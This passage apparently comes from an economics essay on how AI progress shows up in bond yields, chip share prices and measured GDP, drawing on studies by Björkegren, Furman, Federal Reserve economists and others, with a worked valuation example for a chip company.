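Who gets the profits may therefore matter for bonds as well as for shares. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that bond yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download, and fell around releases of closed ones. One possible reason is that open models spread the gains more widely. If so, bonds are more likely to lose value when competition removes AI companies' profits than when a few firms keep them.

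The study is good evidence that investors think AI matters beyond the technology industry, but much weaker evidence about what they expect AI to do. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, together they would have lowered them by three points, yet the ten-year Treasury yield was higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Either other news more than offset the effect or much of it faded.

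### Mathematical breakthroughs and falling chip shares

In autumn 2026, AI produced major mathematical results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems. Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Knab (2026) reports in *Hedge funds dump AI stocks* that October was also one of the worst months in a decade for hedge fund stock pickers, and that they lost more in the first week of November.

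Share prices respond to surprises about profits, and a proof brings in very little revenue. Investors who already expected AI to keep improving had no reason to pay more for shares in a memory maker when those improvements came. A more capable model might even need fewer chips for the same work.

Share prices can also fall while expected profits rise. Suppose investors expect a chip company to earn $10 a share in four years, think the shares will then sell for 20 times profit, and want a return of 10% a year. They will pay about $137 a share today. AI then improves, and they raise their profit forecast to $11. But they also worry about financing and doubt that the boom will last, so they now want a return of 13% a year and expect the shares to sell for only 15 times profit. They will now pay about $101, or 26% less.

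The link between AI news and chip shares had been weak before. When Andrews and Farboodi applied their method to Nvidia and the S&P 500, both mostly moved around AI model releases as they would have around random dates, whether or not forecasters took a release as a sign of faster progress.

The autumn's results made it more plausible that AGI will arrive soon, and the drop in chip shares is only slight evidence against that. The drop is stronger evidence against the other part of Aschenbrenner's thesis, that suppliers will earn very high profits, because investors saw AI improve and still paid less for those profits. But investors had also sold heavily in July and returned in August, so two months of prices don't settle the question.

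### Measured growth so far

The economic effects of AI are still very small compared with what these investors forecast. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. That is a one-time increase in the level of GDP over about two years, not 0.3 points of extra growth every year.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. The extra spending reached 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that three-quarters of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders spend more, raises the effect to about 0.6%. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which Furman thinks are beginning but still small.

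Imports matter less for ARK's forecast of world growth, because a chip made in Taiwan counts towards Taiwan's GDP. Even so, the extra American spending is about $440 billion a year, less than 0.4% of world output. Spread over two years, that would add less than 0.2 points a year to world growth, even if it displaced no other investment. ARK expects new technology investment to add 1.9 points a year.

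Some other investment has shrunk. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of US GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Construction other than data centres and power fell 13% in a year, after adjusting for costs.

Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve economists conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI has had little effect on productivity so far and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. But prices had risen for memory chips and other data-centre inputs, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument about shortages. Suppliers can profit from such shortages well before AI transforms the economy.

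These figures describe the past, and most of them predate the autumn's advances. Companies are spending as if they expect much more. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, Jessica and Jonathan Wachter calculated how much growth would justify that spending. In one of their milder scenarios, the AI sector grows from about 3% to 8% of GDP by 2030. But heavy investment is only evidence of what executives believe, and telecoms executives who invested heavily in the late 1990s turned out to be wrong.

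Forecasts of AI's economic effects by 2030 still differ widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change, and in the modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. More AI progress may not narrow these differences, because *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly it will arrive.

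GDP would also be slow to reflect a collapse. Furman's simulation implies that if the data centre boom ended and the stock market gains vanished, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. A fall in AI shares large enough to ruin a leveraged fund might therefore not cause a recession.
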